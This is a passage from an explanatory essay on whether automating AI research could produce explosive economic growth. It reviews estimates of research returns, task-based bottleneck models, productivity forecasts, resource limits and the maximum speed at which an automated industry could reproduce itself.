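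Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that this method can overstate the returns, and probably does so substantially in computer chess, the software field with the best data. Dividing the two growth rates attributes all progress to measured research, including any that came from elsewhere. They estimate returns of 0.83 for chess. Their 90% intervals for computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming run from below 1 to well above 2. The whole interval is above 1 only for SAT solvers, programs that solve logical constraints.

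Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, bases a newer estimate on the efficiency of running AI models, whereas earlier work mostly measured the efficiency of training them. Running efficiency matters more for this loop because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli estimates that it has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

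| Software field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five ranges excludes values below 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent such an explosion, though the data are limited and the models stylized. Given the chess result and the width of the ranges, even that conclusion seems a little strong.

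Tadepalli also argues that a high λ/β is not enough while people still do some of the research. AI's efficiency (the amount of research a chip can do on the tasks AI has mastered) and its capability (the share of tasks it has mastered) must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold back research. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labor.

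Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

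Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

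### Combining software, hardware and general research

A software explosion would multiply virtual researchers, not goods. Aghion and colleagues make this point by separating cognitive from physical tasks. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence adds little to output unless it finds ways to make those tasks more productive.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines these loops in a single model. Research in software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy forms a network in which progress in one sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. "Explosive" growth in the title means growth that keeps accelerating, and in the cases below it is hyperbolic.

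A short derivation shows how the parts fit together. Let C be the supply of AI labor. It depends on software quality S, hardware quality H and the amount of money invested in computers, which grows with output Y. So

g_C = g_S + g_H + g_Y.

Let f_S, f_H and f_A be the shares of tasks that AI performs in software, hardware and general research, and f_Y its share of the labor tasks in production. If tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas form and human labor stays constant, 1% more AI labor raises the total work in a sector by f%, where f is AI's share of that sector's tasks. Each β now measures the drag relative to λ, so 1/β is the return to research.

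In software research, effective research input grows at the rate f_S g_C, which can sustain progress at the rate g_S = f_S g_C/β_S. Likewise, g_H = f_H g_C/β_H for hardware and g_A = f_A g_C/β_A for general technology. AI labor raises output directly and general technology raises it indirectly, with capital accumulation multiplying the effect of technology by 1/(1−α). Output therefore grows at the rate g_Y = f_Y g_C + g_A/(1−α).

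Adding these up, 1% of growth in AI labor makes possible further growth in AI labor equal to the following sum, in percent:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A).

If the sum exceeds 1, the combined loop more than replaces what it uses up, and growth is hyperbolic. If it is less than 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, sustains it.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. The value of β_H corresponds to returns of 5 for semiconductors, and the value of β_A corresponds to returns of about one-third for the whole economy. When α is one-third, each sector contributes the following amounts.

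| Sector | If AI does all tasks | If AI does 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | 1 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.48 | 0.02 |

If AI did the same share of tasks in all four sectors, the sum would be 7.48 times that share, so it would pass 1 at about 13%. If only software and hardware research were automated, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, of tasks in each. For hardware research alone, it would be 1/5, or 20%. Fully automating software research alone would bring the sum to exactly 1, the boundary between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Fully automating general research would leave the sum below 1 unless another sector were also at least partly automated.

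These thresholds are low because the returns to hardware research are high. If the hardware return were 3 instead of 5, with everything else unchanged, the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 33%. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give reasons to adjust the figure in both directions. Human thinking may be only 60% of the input to hardware research, which would cut the return from 5 to about 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, which might double it to 6. They settle on about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and accept that approaching physical limits could lower it further.

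Davidson and colleagues also simulate a path calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the equations reach a singularity within six years. The sum in the condition above is 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.02, or about 1.32. The six years start when software research becomes fully automated, so the simulation does not forecast explosive growth within six years from today.

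Since the other sectors add 0.32, the return to software research only has to exceed about 0.68 for this result to hold. The chess estimate of 0.83 would be high enough, but the bottom of Tadepalli's range, 0.45, would not.

The 5% assumption is more fragile. In a Cobb–Douglas sector, unlimited AI labor on 5% of the tasks can raise total research without limit. If tasks are complements with σ at 0.5, it raises research by at most 11%, even after people move to the other tasks. A fixed 5% would then add almost nothing to the loop in the long run. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, which makes the speed of automation as important as its extent at any one time. Similarly, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the strength of the field's bottlenecks, how many tasks AI performs,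 and how well it performs them.

The conclusion also requires returns to research to hold up throughout the acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any acceleration to end eventually, as λ/β falls below 1 near physical limits. Leaving aside regulation and other human limits, they estimate a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for chip design alone, 80% for chip production (including robots that build the factories), and 90% for all three together. They call these figures very rough, and they published the work as a research note to get feedback.

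### Can research run in parallel?

Some of the evidence for these loops also fits a much less dramatic explanation. Bloom and colleagues' data determine the ratio λ/β, but not λ and β separately. A ratio of one-third could mean that both are large or that both are close to zero. If they are close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find, and growth has stayed flat because additional researchers add little.

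A project might need two months of thinking and ten months of experiments, each of which has to wait for the result of the last. Unlimited AI researchers could remove the two months of thinking, making progress 20% faster, but no more than that. In models of this kind, the rate of technological progress has a ceiling, and automation only moves the economy closer to it.

Trammell and Korinek reply that this problem may affect AI less than people, because a larger budget can buy a larger integrated system instead of more separate researchers. Better technology could also raise the ceiling, for instance by speeding up experiments, though they consider how far it could do so a matter for speculation. Even a fixed ceiling on technological progress would not rule out the double-exponential growth that can come from automating production.

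### Would anyone pay for the research?

Firms invest in research for the profits they can earn before a rival's invention replaces theirs. Economists call this replacement creative destruction. Faster progress leaves less time to earn those profits. Suppose an invention costs $10 million and earns $5 million a year. Ignoring interest, it has to stay ahead of its rivals for two years to pay for itself. If firms expect the next invention to arrive after one year, none of them will fund this one. Many growth models with creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research, and they still do not predict explosive growth.

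Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating research can slow growth. Each innovation has two steps, one done by machines and one by people. As AI speeds up the machine step, innovations replace each other sooner, so the return to human work on the other step falls. If the machine step becomes instantaneous, the private return to human research falls to zero and growth tapers off.

This objection concerns incentives, so it is weaker when AI also makes research cheaper. In the example above, an invention that cost $5 million would break even after one year. A larger economy also raises the profits from each invention. Governments could fund research that firms would not, and a company with a secure lead could keep replacing its own products. But a competitive market could still invest too little to drive hyperbolic growth, even when the loop is technically strong enough to produce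 it.

### Data and experiments

Virtual researchers may also run short of data. Much recent progress in AI came from text and images on the internet, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that further advances may require information about what people learn at work. If this information is a gross complement to research, a software explosion would stall once it had used up the data the economy provides.

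However, economic activity generates data, so any limit from scarce data would loosen as the economy grew. For this reason, data and capital together produce hyperbolic growth in Farboodi and colleagues' model. AI may also come to need less data. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the data required for a given capability has roughly halved each year. If people now learn from about a ten-thousandth as much data as AI does, AI would close the gap in about 13 years at that rate. Both effects would matter more over a decade or two than over the few years of a software explosion.

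Computing power for experiments is a more immediate constraint. AI researchers can propose a new training method, but they need chips to test whether it works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate how well research labor can replace this computing. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. Their alternative model allows for experiments that have to grow with the largest AI systems. In that model the elasticity of substitution, σ, is close to zero, so additional researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data on research computing and wages are thin, and which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

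Tadepalli's simulation leaves this constraint out because it uses computing power only to run AI researchers. If the alternative model is closer to the truth, the share of draws with a software explosion is too high. The loops through hardware and output would still work, since better chips and more investment both expand the computing power available for experiments. But these loops could move no faster than companies could design, build and install the chips.

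## The case that bottlenecks keep growth moderate

Many economists expect growth to stay moderate even if AI becomes extremely capable. They argue that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Their argument builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that when some industries improve quickly and others slowly, the slow ones take up a growing part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

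Suppose people always consume food and nursing in equal amounts, and a unit of either takes one hour of work, so one unit of each takes two hours. If farming becomes ten times as productive, the pair takes 1.1 hours, and the same workforce can produce 82% more. A second tenfold improvement cuts the time to 1.01 hours, which adds only 9%, and a third adds less than 1%. Food's share of costs falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%. Growth slows even though farming improves as fast as before, because almost all the work is now nursing.

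Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, notes that an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of output to a couple of percent. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, but economic growth has not accelerated. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, he says, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

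### The task model

Aghion and colleagues built this idea into a model of automation. They divide production into many tasks, all of them essential. If X is the amount done of each task, output is

Y = A × [average of X^p over all tasks]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume σ is below 1, which makes p negative and the tasks gross complements.

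At first, one unit of labor does one unit of any task. Once people automate a task, one unit of capital can do it instead. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do. If capital and labor spread evenly over their own tasks, each automated task gets K/m units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−m) units of labor, so

Y = A × [m (K/m)^p + (1−m) (L/(1−m))^p]^(1/p).

Automation therefore spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. This raises output as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task.

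Now suppose that machines become unlimited. Because p is negative, the first term in the brackets disappears, which leaves

Y = A L (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ)).

If people did all the tasks to begin with, output was AL. Unlimited machines on a share m of tasks therefore multiply output by at most (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ)). When tasks differ in importance, the automated tasks' share of total costs, ω, replaces m, and the factor becomes (1−ω)^(−1/(1−σ)).

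When σ = 0.5, the model works like a series of steps whose times add up. If half the steps take no time, the total time halves. The workers from those steps can then join the others, which doubles the number of people on each remaining step and halves the time again, so output rises fourfold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, more cautiously assume that the freed workers do not move to other tasks. The exponent is then −σ/(1−σ), and the gains are much smaller.

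| Cost share of tasks that become free | Output multiple, σ = 0.5 | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | Output multiple, σ = 0.5, workers do not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 10 |

Jones and Tonetti apply their version to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. With σ at 0.3, making cognitive work that accounts for a third of output free would raise output by less than a fifth. If the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks and the equipment there grew in proportion, the gain would be about 78%. Therefore, for a large automation shock, whether people can change jobs matters as much as the elasticity.

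Even these ceilings assume that adding machines always gets more of the automated task done. Benjamin Jones doubts that this holds for many things people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. Faster travel would require a new kind of vehicle, so the bottleneck would move from driving to invention.

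### Steady automation gives steady growth

A ceiling on the gain from any fixed set of tasks does not stop growth, because the set can expand. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction a of the remaining human tasks each year. The share left to people, 1−m, then shrinks at rate a. If machines are plentiful, output per worker grows at the rate

a/(1−σ).

With σ = 0.5 and a = 1%, growth is 2% a year. After 69 years, half the tasks are left to automate and output per worker has quadrupled. After another 69 years, a quarter are left and output per worker has quadrupled again.

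Growth does not accelerate, because two changes offset each other. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so the number of newly automated tasks falls. But each newly automated task adds more to growth, because the economy depends more heavily on the tasks that people still do. If machines took over 1% of the *original* tasks each year instead, growth would rise from 2% at the start to 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, and people would have no tasks left after 100.

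The steady path also fits the Kaldor facts. With a gross saving rate of 21%, depreciation of 5% and growth of 2%, capital settles at three times annual output. If σ = 0.5, capital earns a third of all income and workers earn the other two-thirds, even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Workers keep this share because the price of the few remaining human tasks rises enough to make up for their small number.

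This balance fails if automation outpaces the supply of machines, which happens in the same example when a exceeds 8%. Machines become the scarce input, the labor share falls toward zero, and the economy comes to follow the AK model of self-replicating machines, growing at 21% − 5% = 16% a year.

Research can follow the same pattern. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the effective number of researchers grows at n + a/(1−σ), where n is population growth. The earlier condition for steady technology growth becomes

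g_A = λ[n + a/(1−σ)]/β.

With λ = 1, β = 3, σ = 0.5 and both n and a at 1%, technology improves by 1% a year instead of 0.33%. This is a large and lasting increase, but the growth rate stays constant at the higher level.

These results depend on the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues assume rather than explain. They admit that economists know too little to say how that pace responds to research. Their steady path also requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. If machines keep improving at tasks they already do, growth generally does not stay balanced.

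### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti try to supply the missing evidence. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and judge how far each task was automated at different dates. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

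Jones and Tonetti's main value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. A meta-analysis puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about that level, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks. As further support, they note that computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, which is what one would expect if computers complement other inputs.

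With σ at 0.3 and automation at 1.7% a year, the formula a/(1−σ) implies that labor-augmenting productivity grows by about 2.4% a year. It grew by 2.3%, so automation accounts for all of the growth, and people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do. Machines improved at automated tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the same third of tasks, with less and less effect on overall productivity.

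The weak point is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the guaranteed gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap has also changed between drafts. Their January 2026 version put a slightly different measure of it at 5 points or more. The broad conclusion that growth came from extending machines to new tasks is more plausible than the exact percentages.

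### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research reinforce each other. More output funds more research, which improves machines, and the better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They simulate one future in which machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

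| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial growth | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run | Up to 19% a year | Infinite output by about 2060 |

The long-run results in both columns assume that the share of tasks left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. If 3% of tasks must always stay human, growth in either future eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private-business simulation, which assumption is used makes no visible difference for 75 years, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. We might therefore learn little from the next few decades of data about whether full automation is possible.

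Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the loop in one number. Growth is hyperbolic if the number exceeds 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is lower. They get 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With the population growing 1% a year, 0.95 implies that even in the slow scenario growth eventually reaches 0.95 × 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. A small error in the inputs could push the number past 1. So even on historical trends, their model implies only that growth takes a very long time to accelerate, not that it stays moderate forever.

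Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* places the likely outcome between the two extremes. He writes that annual growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually removes almost all the bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. Jones has worked for the AI company Anthropic since June 30, 2026, but he finished the essay before the company approached him.

### Acemoglu's estimate and a larger one

Other economists estimate how much AI will add to productivity over ten years rather than in the long run. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is among the lowest. He multiplies together the share of output that comes from tasks AI could affect, the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable, the average cost saving, and labor's share of the value of that work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got an estimate ten times as large. The MIT Stone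 Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

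The gap comes from differences in three inputs, which multiply together. Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times as large, their share worth automating is 2.2 times as large, and their cost saving is 1.5 times as large. All the inputs date from 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now, so both estimates are more useful as illustrations than as current forecasts.

The formula cannot produce explosive growth. Even if AI affected every task and were always worth using, Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give a gain of 40% × 57%, or about 23% over ten years. That is about 2 percentage points a year, before counting any increase in capital. The formula measures savings on existing work and leaves out machines that build more machines and research that speeds itself up, so its results are not evidence against either mechanism.

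### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas made a broader case that accepts rapid progress in AI itself. Moll and Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect capabilities to explode, and agree that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to be true together:

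1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

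The second condition is Baumol's cost disease in another form. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs that are hard to automate and "relational" goods, whose value depends on the person providing them. If people spend most of their new income on these, growth in the automated industries contributes less and less to overall growth.

The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions, which are also the two that the task model describes. The fifth is too strong, since self-replicating machines can produce double-digit growth without any technical progress if they are cheap enough. The fourth matters only if the damage is enormous. Losses from cyber incidents would have to rise by more than 4% of output every year to pull growth down from 15% to below 10%.

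Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before thinking about growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year is enough to double income in that time. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average about 6% over the next ten to double income by year 15. This arithmetic shows how extreme a forecast of sustained double-digit growth is, though it doesn't rule such growth out.

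Moll has also bet on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US output per person, in any quarter through the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. The bet uses the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count as fast growth. AI systems do not count as people when output per person is calculated.

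MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet breaks even at a 20% chance of fast growth. But the growth rate MacAskill's side needs to win is well above Moll and Imas's own dividing line. If growth reached 12% a year, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas consider growth that fast extremely unlikely.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Those who expect explosive growth mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how long they last. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. The post predicts at least 30% by then because its author expects automation to come earlier.

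In the formula a/(1−σ) for growth, a is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires a to be about 7%, which is about four times the postwar rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. At 7%, the tasks left to people halve every ten years. For 30% growth they would have to halve about every three years, and investment would have to supply machines fast enough to do the work.

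Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives reasons to expect automation to speed up. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks. Coey argues that firms would instead direct research toward the tasks that held them back, because those would be the most profitable to automate. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow through investment. The model does omit both, although a high reward for automating a task does not make it technically easy. Coey acknowledges that suggesting these changes is much easier than modeling them. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues does allow a singularity despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

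A second reply is that the ceiling exists but is high, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example of a hundredfold jump in output. The next table spreads the gains at σ = 0.5, with workers free to move, evenly over periods of different lengths.

| Cost share of tasks that become free | Growth if it takes 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 15% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
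| 90% | 58% | 17% | 8% |

If half of all tasks become free over 30 years, growth is within Moll and Imas's 4–5% baseline, but if this happens over ten years, growth reaches the level that Moll has bet against.

Replying to Benjamin Jones, Davidson argues that the early gains could be especially large because first-rate expertise is scarce today. AI could give everyone as much medical advice, teaching or therapy as they wanted, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Most of this would not need new infrastructure, and it would come before Baumol's cost disease reduced the value of further improvements.

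Benjamin Jones finds such a pace hard to imagine for the rest of the economy. At 30% growth, productivity doubles about every two and a half years, and he expects this to require new kinds of equipment almost everywhere. If something replaced air travel, for example, airlines' planes and pilots' skills would lose their value, and both groups would have reason to ask governments to block the replacement.

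## The case that acceleration must end

Even people who expect machines to overcome every bottleneck mostly accept that growth cannot speed up forever. "Acceleration must end" can mean that output cannot become infinite, that the growth rate cannot keep rising, or that growth must stop. Finite matter and energy rule out infinite output. The growth rate has a ceiling because machines take time to build other machines. Whether growth must stop is harder to settle, because it depends on whether people can keep finding more valuable uses for the same resources.

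### How to read a singularity

One objection to models of explosive growth is that some of them predict infinite output at a finite date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replies that economists intend a model to apply only within certain bounds. A model can be informative about the next hundredfold increase in output and still fail before the next trillionfold one. Some models, including those with double-exponential growth, never reach infinite output.

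The equation must therefore stop holding by the date of its singularity. The same is true of equations for AI progress. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, software, chip technology and chip production would each level off at an effective limit, and diminishing returns or regulation could slow them long before that.

Growth can accelerate for almost as long with a ceiling on output as without one. The hyperbolic economy that starts with growth of 3% a year reaches its singularity after 33.3 years. If output can never exceed 8,600 times its starting level, which is about how far energy use could rise before it equaled all the sunlight that reaches Earth, output following the equation would reach that ceiling less than two days before the singularity.

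A second limit, on speed, allows output to double at most once a year. It takes effect much earlier than the ceiling, about 17 months before the singularity, when output is 23 times its starting level. From then on growth is exponential, and the economy reaches the 8,600-fold ceiling in year 40 instead of year 33. The two limits remove the singularity but leave almost 32 years of accelerating growth unchanged.

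### A fixed supply of land

The simplest way to include natural resources is to give them the role that labor has in the Solow model. Suppose machines can do all the work, and let W stand for a fixed supply of land and other natural resources:

Y = A K^α W^(1−α).

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so growth is again g/(1−α), where g is the rate of technical progress. The exponent 1−α is now the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that this share is below 5% and not noticeably rising. At 5%, technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1%/0.05 = 20%. With capital's share at today's one-third, the same progress gives only 1.5%.

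If technology improves at a steady rate, the fixed factor prevents growth from accelerating forever, and the growth rate settles at 20%. But growth can still be hyperbolic if machines also do enough of the research.

A resource share of 10% would halve the 20% figure, which is also a long-run rate that the economy may approach very slowly. Suppose people save 20% of gross output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If $100 of machines yields $150 of output a year, roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the cost of AI workers implies, growth starts at about 25% and drifts down toward 20%. If $100 of machines yields only $29, the American ratio of output to capital in 2019, growth starts below 2% and takes about 120 years to reach 10%. So a small resource share makes fast growth sustainable, but reaching it soon requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce.

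Land also affects wages. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines substitute perfectly for workers, wages stagnate in the long run even when technical progress raises the productivity of both equally. This is because the growing stock of machines competes with workers for the same land. If progress improves only the machines, wages fall.

### When resources become the bottleneck

The formula above assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources, is exactly 1. If the two are gross complements, the resource share does not stay at 5%. In the next table, the share starts at 5% and the number of machines grows while resources and technology stay fixed.

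| Machines, as a multiple of the start | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Resource share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% |

When σ is 0.5, output can never rise more than 20-fold, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of resources. The limit would be 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 160,000-fold at σ = 0.8.

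Only resource-saving technology can raise the ceiling. Let Z be the amount of useful work the economy gets from each unit of resources. Once machines are plentiful, output is proportional to ZW, and since W is fixed, output grows as fast as Z. If Z rises by 1% a year, output then grows by 1%, not 20%. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as they seem to in the American economy, that rate declines over time, even though machines do all the production and research.

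Today's low resource share does not rule out this harsher case. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods and much higher over long ones. They infer that the share has stayed low only because people kept developing technology that saves resources. People had generations to develop that technology while the economy grew by a few percent a year. In an economy growing at 30%, firms would have much less time to find substitutes, so the lower, short-run elasticity might be more relevant.

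Even then, acceleration could continue for some time before resources stopped it. If machines do all the research, the earlier condition for hyperbolic growth is that the resource share of income stays below λ/β, the return to research. With λ/β at one-third, growth starts to slow only once that share reaches about a third. By then, output has risen almost sevenfold in the σ = 0.5 example, which takes about seven years at 30% growth, and about 2,000-fold with σ = 0.8.

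Resource use itself also seems to have a lot of room to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals, which electronics manufacturers need, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so supplies should last as long as there is energy to extract them. If output could rise a hundredfold before land or energy ran short, 30% annual growth could last almost 18 years.

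Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate the risk of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. After agriculture began, growth rates rose about thirtyfold before slow population growth ended the acceleration. From this they derived a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They settled on a substantially lower figure, partly because replacing human workers with AI could produce a burst of fast growth anyway. The estimated rate is very uncertain in either direction because it is inferred from only one past bottleneck.

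### A finite stock of discoveries

In the models, β, the drag from ideas getting harder to find, is usually constant. But the number of useful technologies may be finite. Trammell and Korinek point out that, if so, β must eventually rise without bound and technical progress must fall to zero.

Suppose technology can never exceed some maximum, and a given research effort makes progress in proportion to the fraction still undiscovered. If a is the fraction of the maximum already reached, the growth rate of technology is proportional to 1−a. The implied value of β, the percentage fall in that growth rate when technology improves by 1%, is then

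β = a/(1−a).

β is 0.1 when technology is at 10% of its maximum, 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so there may be little sign for most of the way that the stock is finite. If machines do all the research, λ is 1 and the resource share is 5%, growth keeps accelerating until β reaches 20, when technology is at 95% of its maximum.

Nobody knows the maximum or how close current technology is to it, and progress could be uneven. But if the stock of technologies is finite, growth driven by new technology cannot last forever. After that, growth can come only from accumulating more machines, and it too eventually stops if resources are fixed. If the resource share stays at 5%, this could take a very long time, but if machines and resources are gross complements, the economy reaches the ceiling in the table much sooner.

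### How fast industry could copy itself

The growth rate has a separate limit, because a factory must be built before it can produce anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving who writes as djbinder, estimates this limit using American input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The estimate assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, factories run at emergency levels, and people reinvest everything the economy produces.

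With present-day technology, the maximum growth rate is 115% a year, compounded continuously, at which the economy would double about every seven months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power reduces the maximum to 48%, or a doubling every 17 months. Energy accounts for most of the limit, because a solar power industry would need about 1.6 years of its own output to build a copy of itself, while the steel industry needs only about 19 days of its output. *The Industrial Explosion* uses other methods and finds a similar speed. It tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

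These are upper limits, since people will not reinvest everything. If they consumed half of net output, growth in the solar-powered economy would fall to roughly 24%, compounded continuously, or 27% a year. This rate, which assumes no technical progress, is just below the threshold for explosive growth.

Better technology would raise the limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* outlines a solar power system made of thin plastic film that lasts only a year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines. In about ten days, it would generate enough energy to build a copy of itself. Allowing for the factories that make the parts, and the time needed to build those factories, the energy system could double in about 16 days. Other versions of the design would double in 9 to 23 days.

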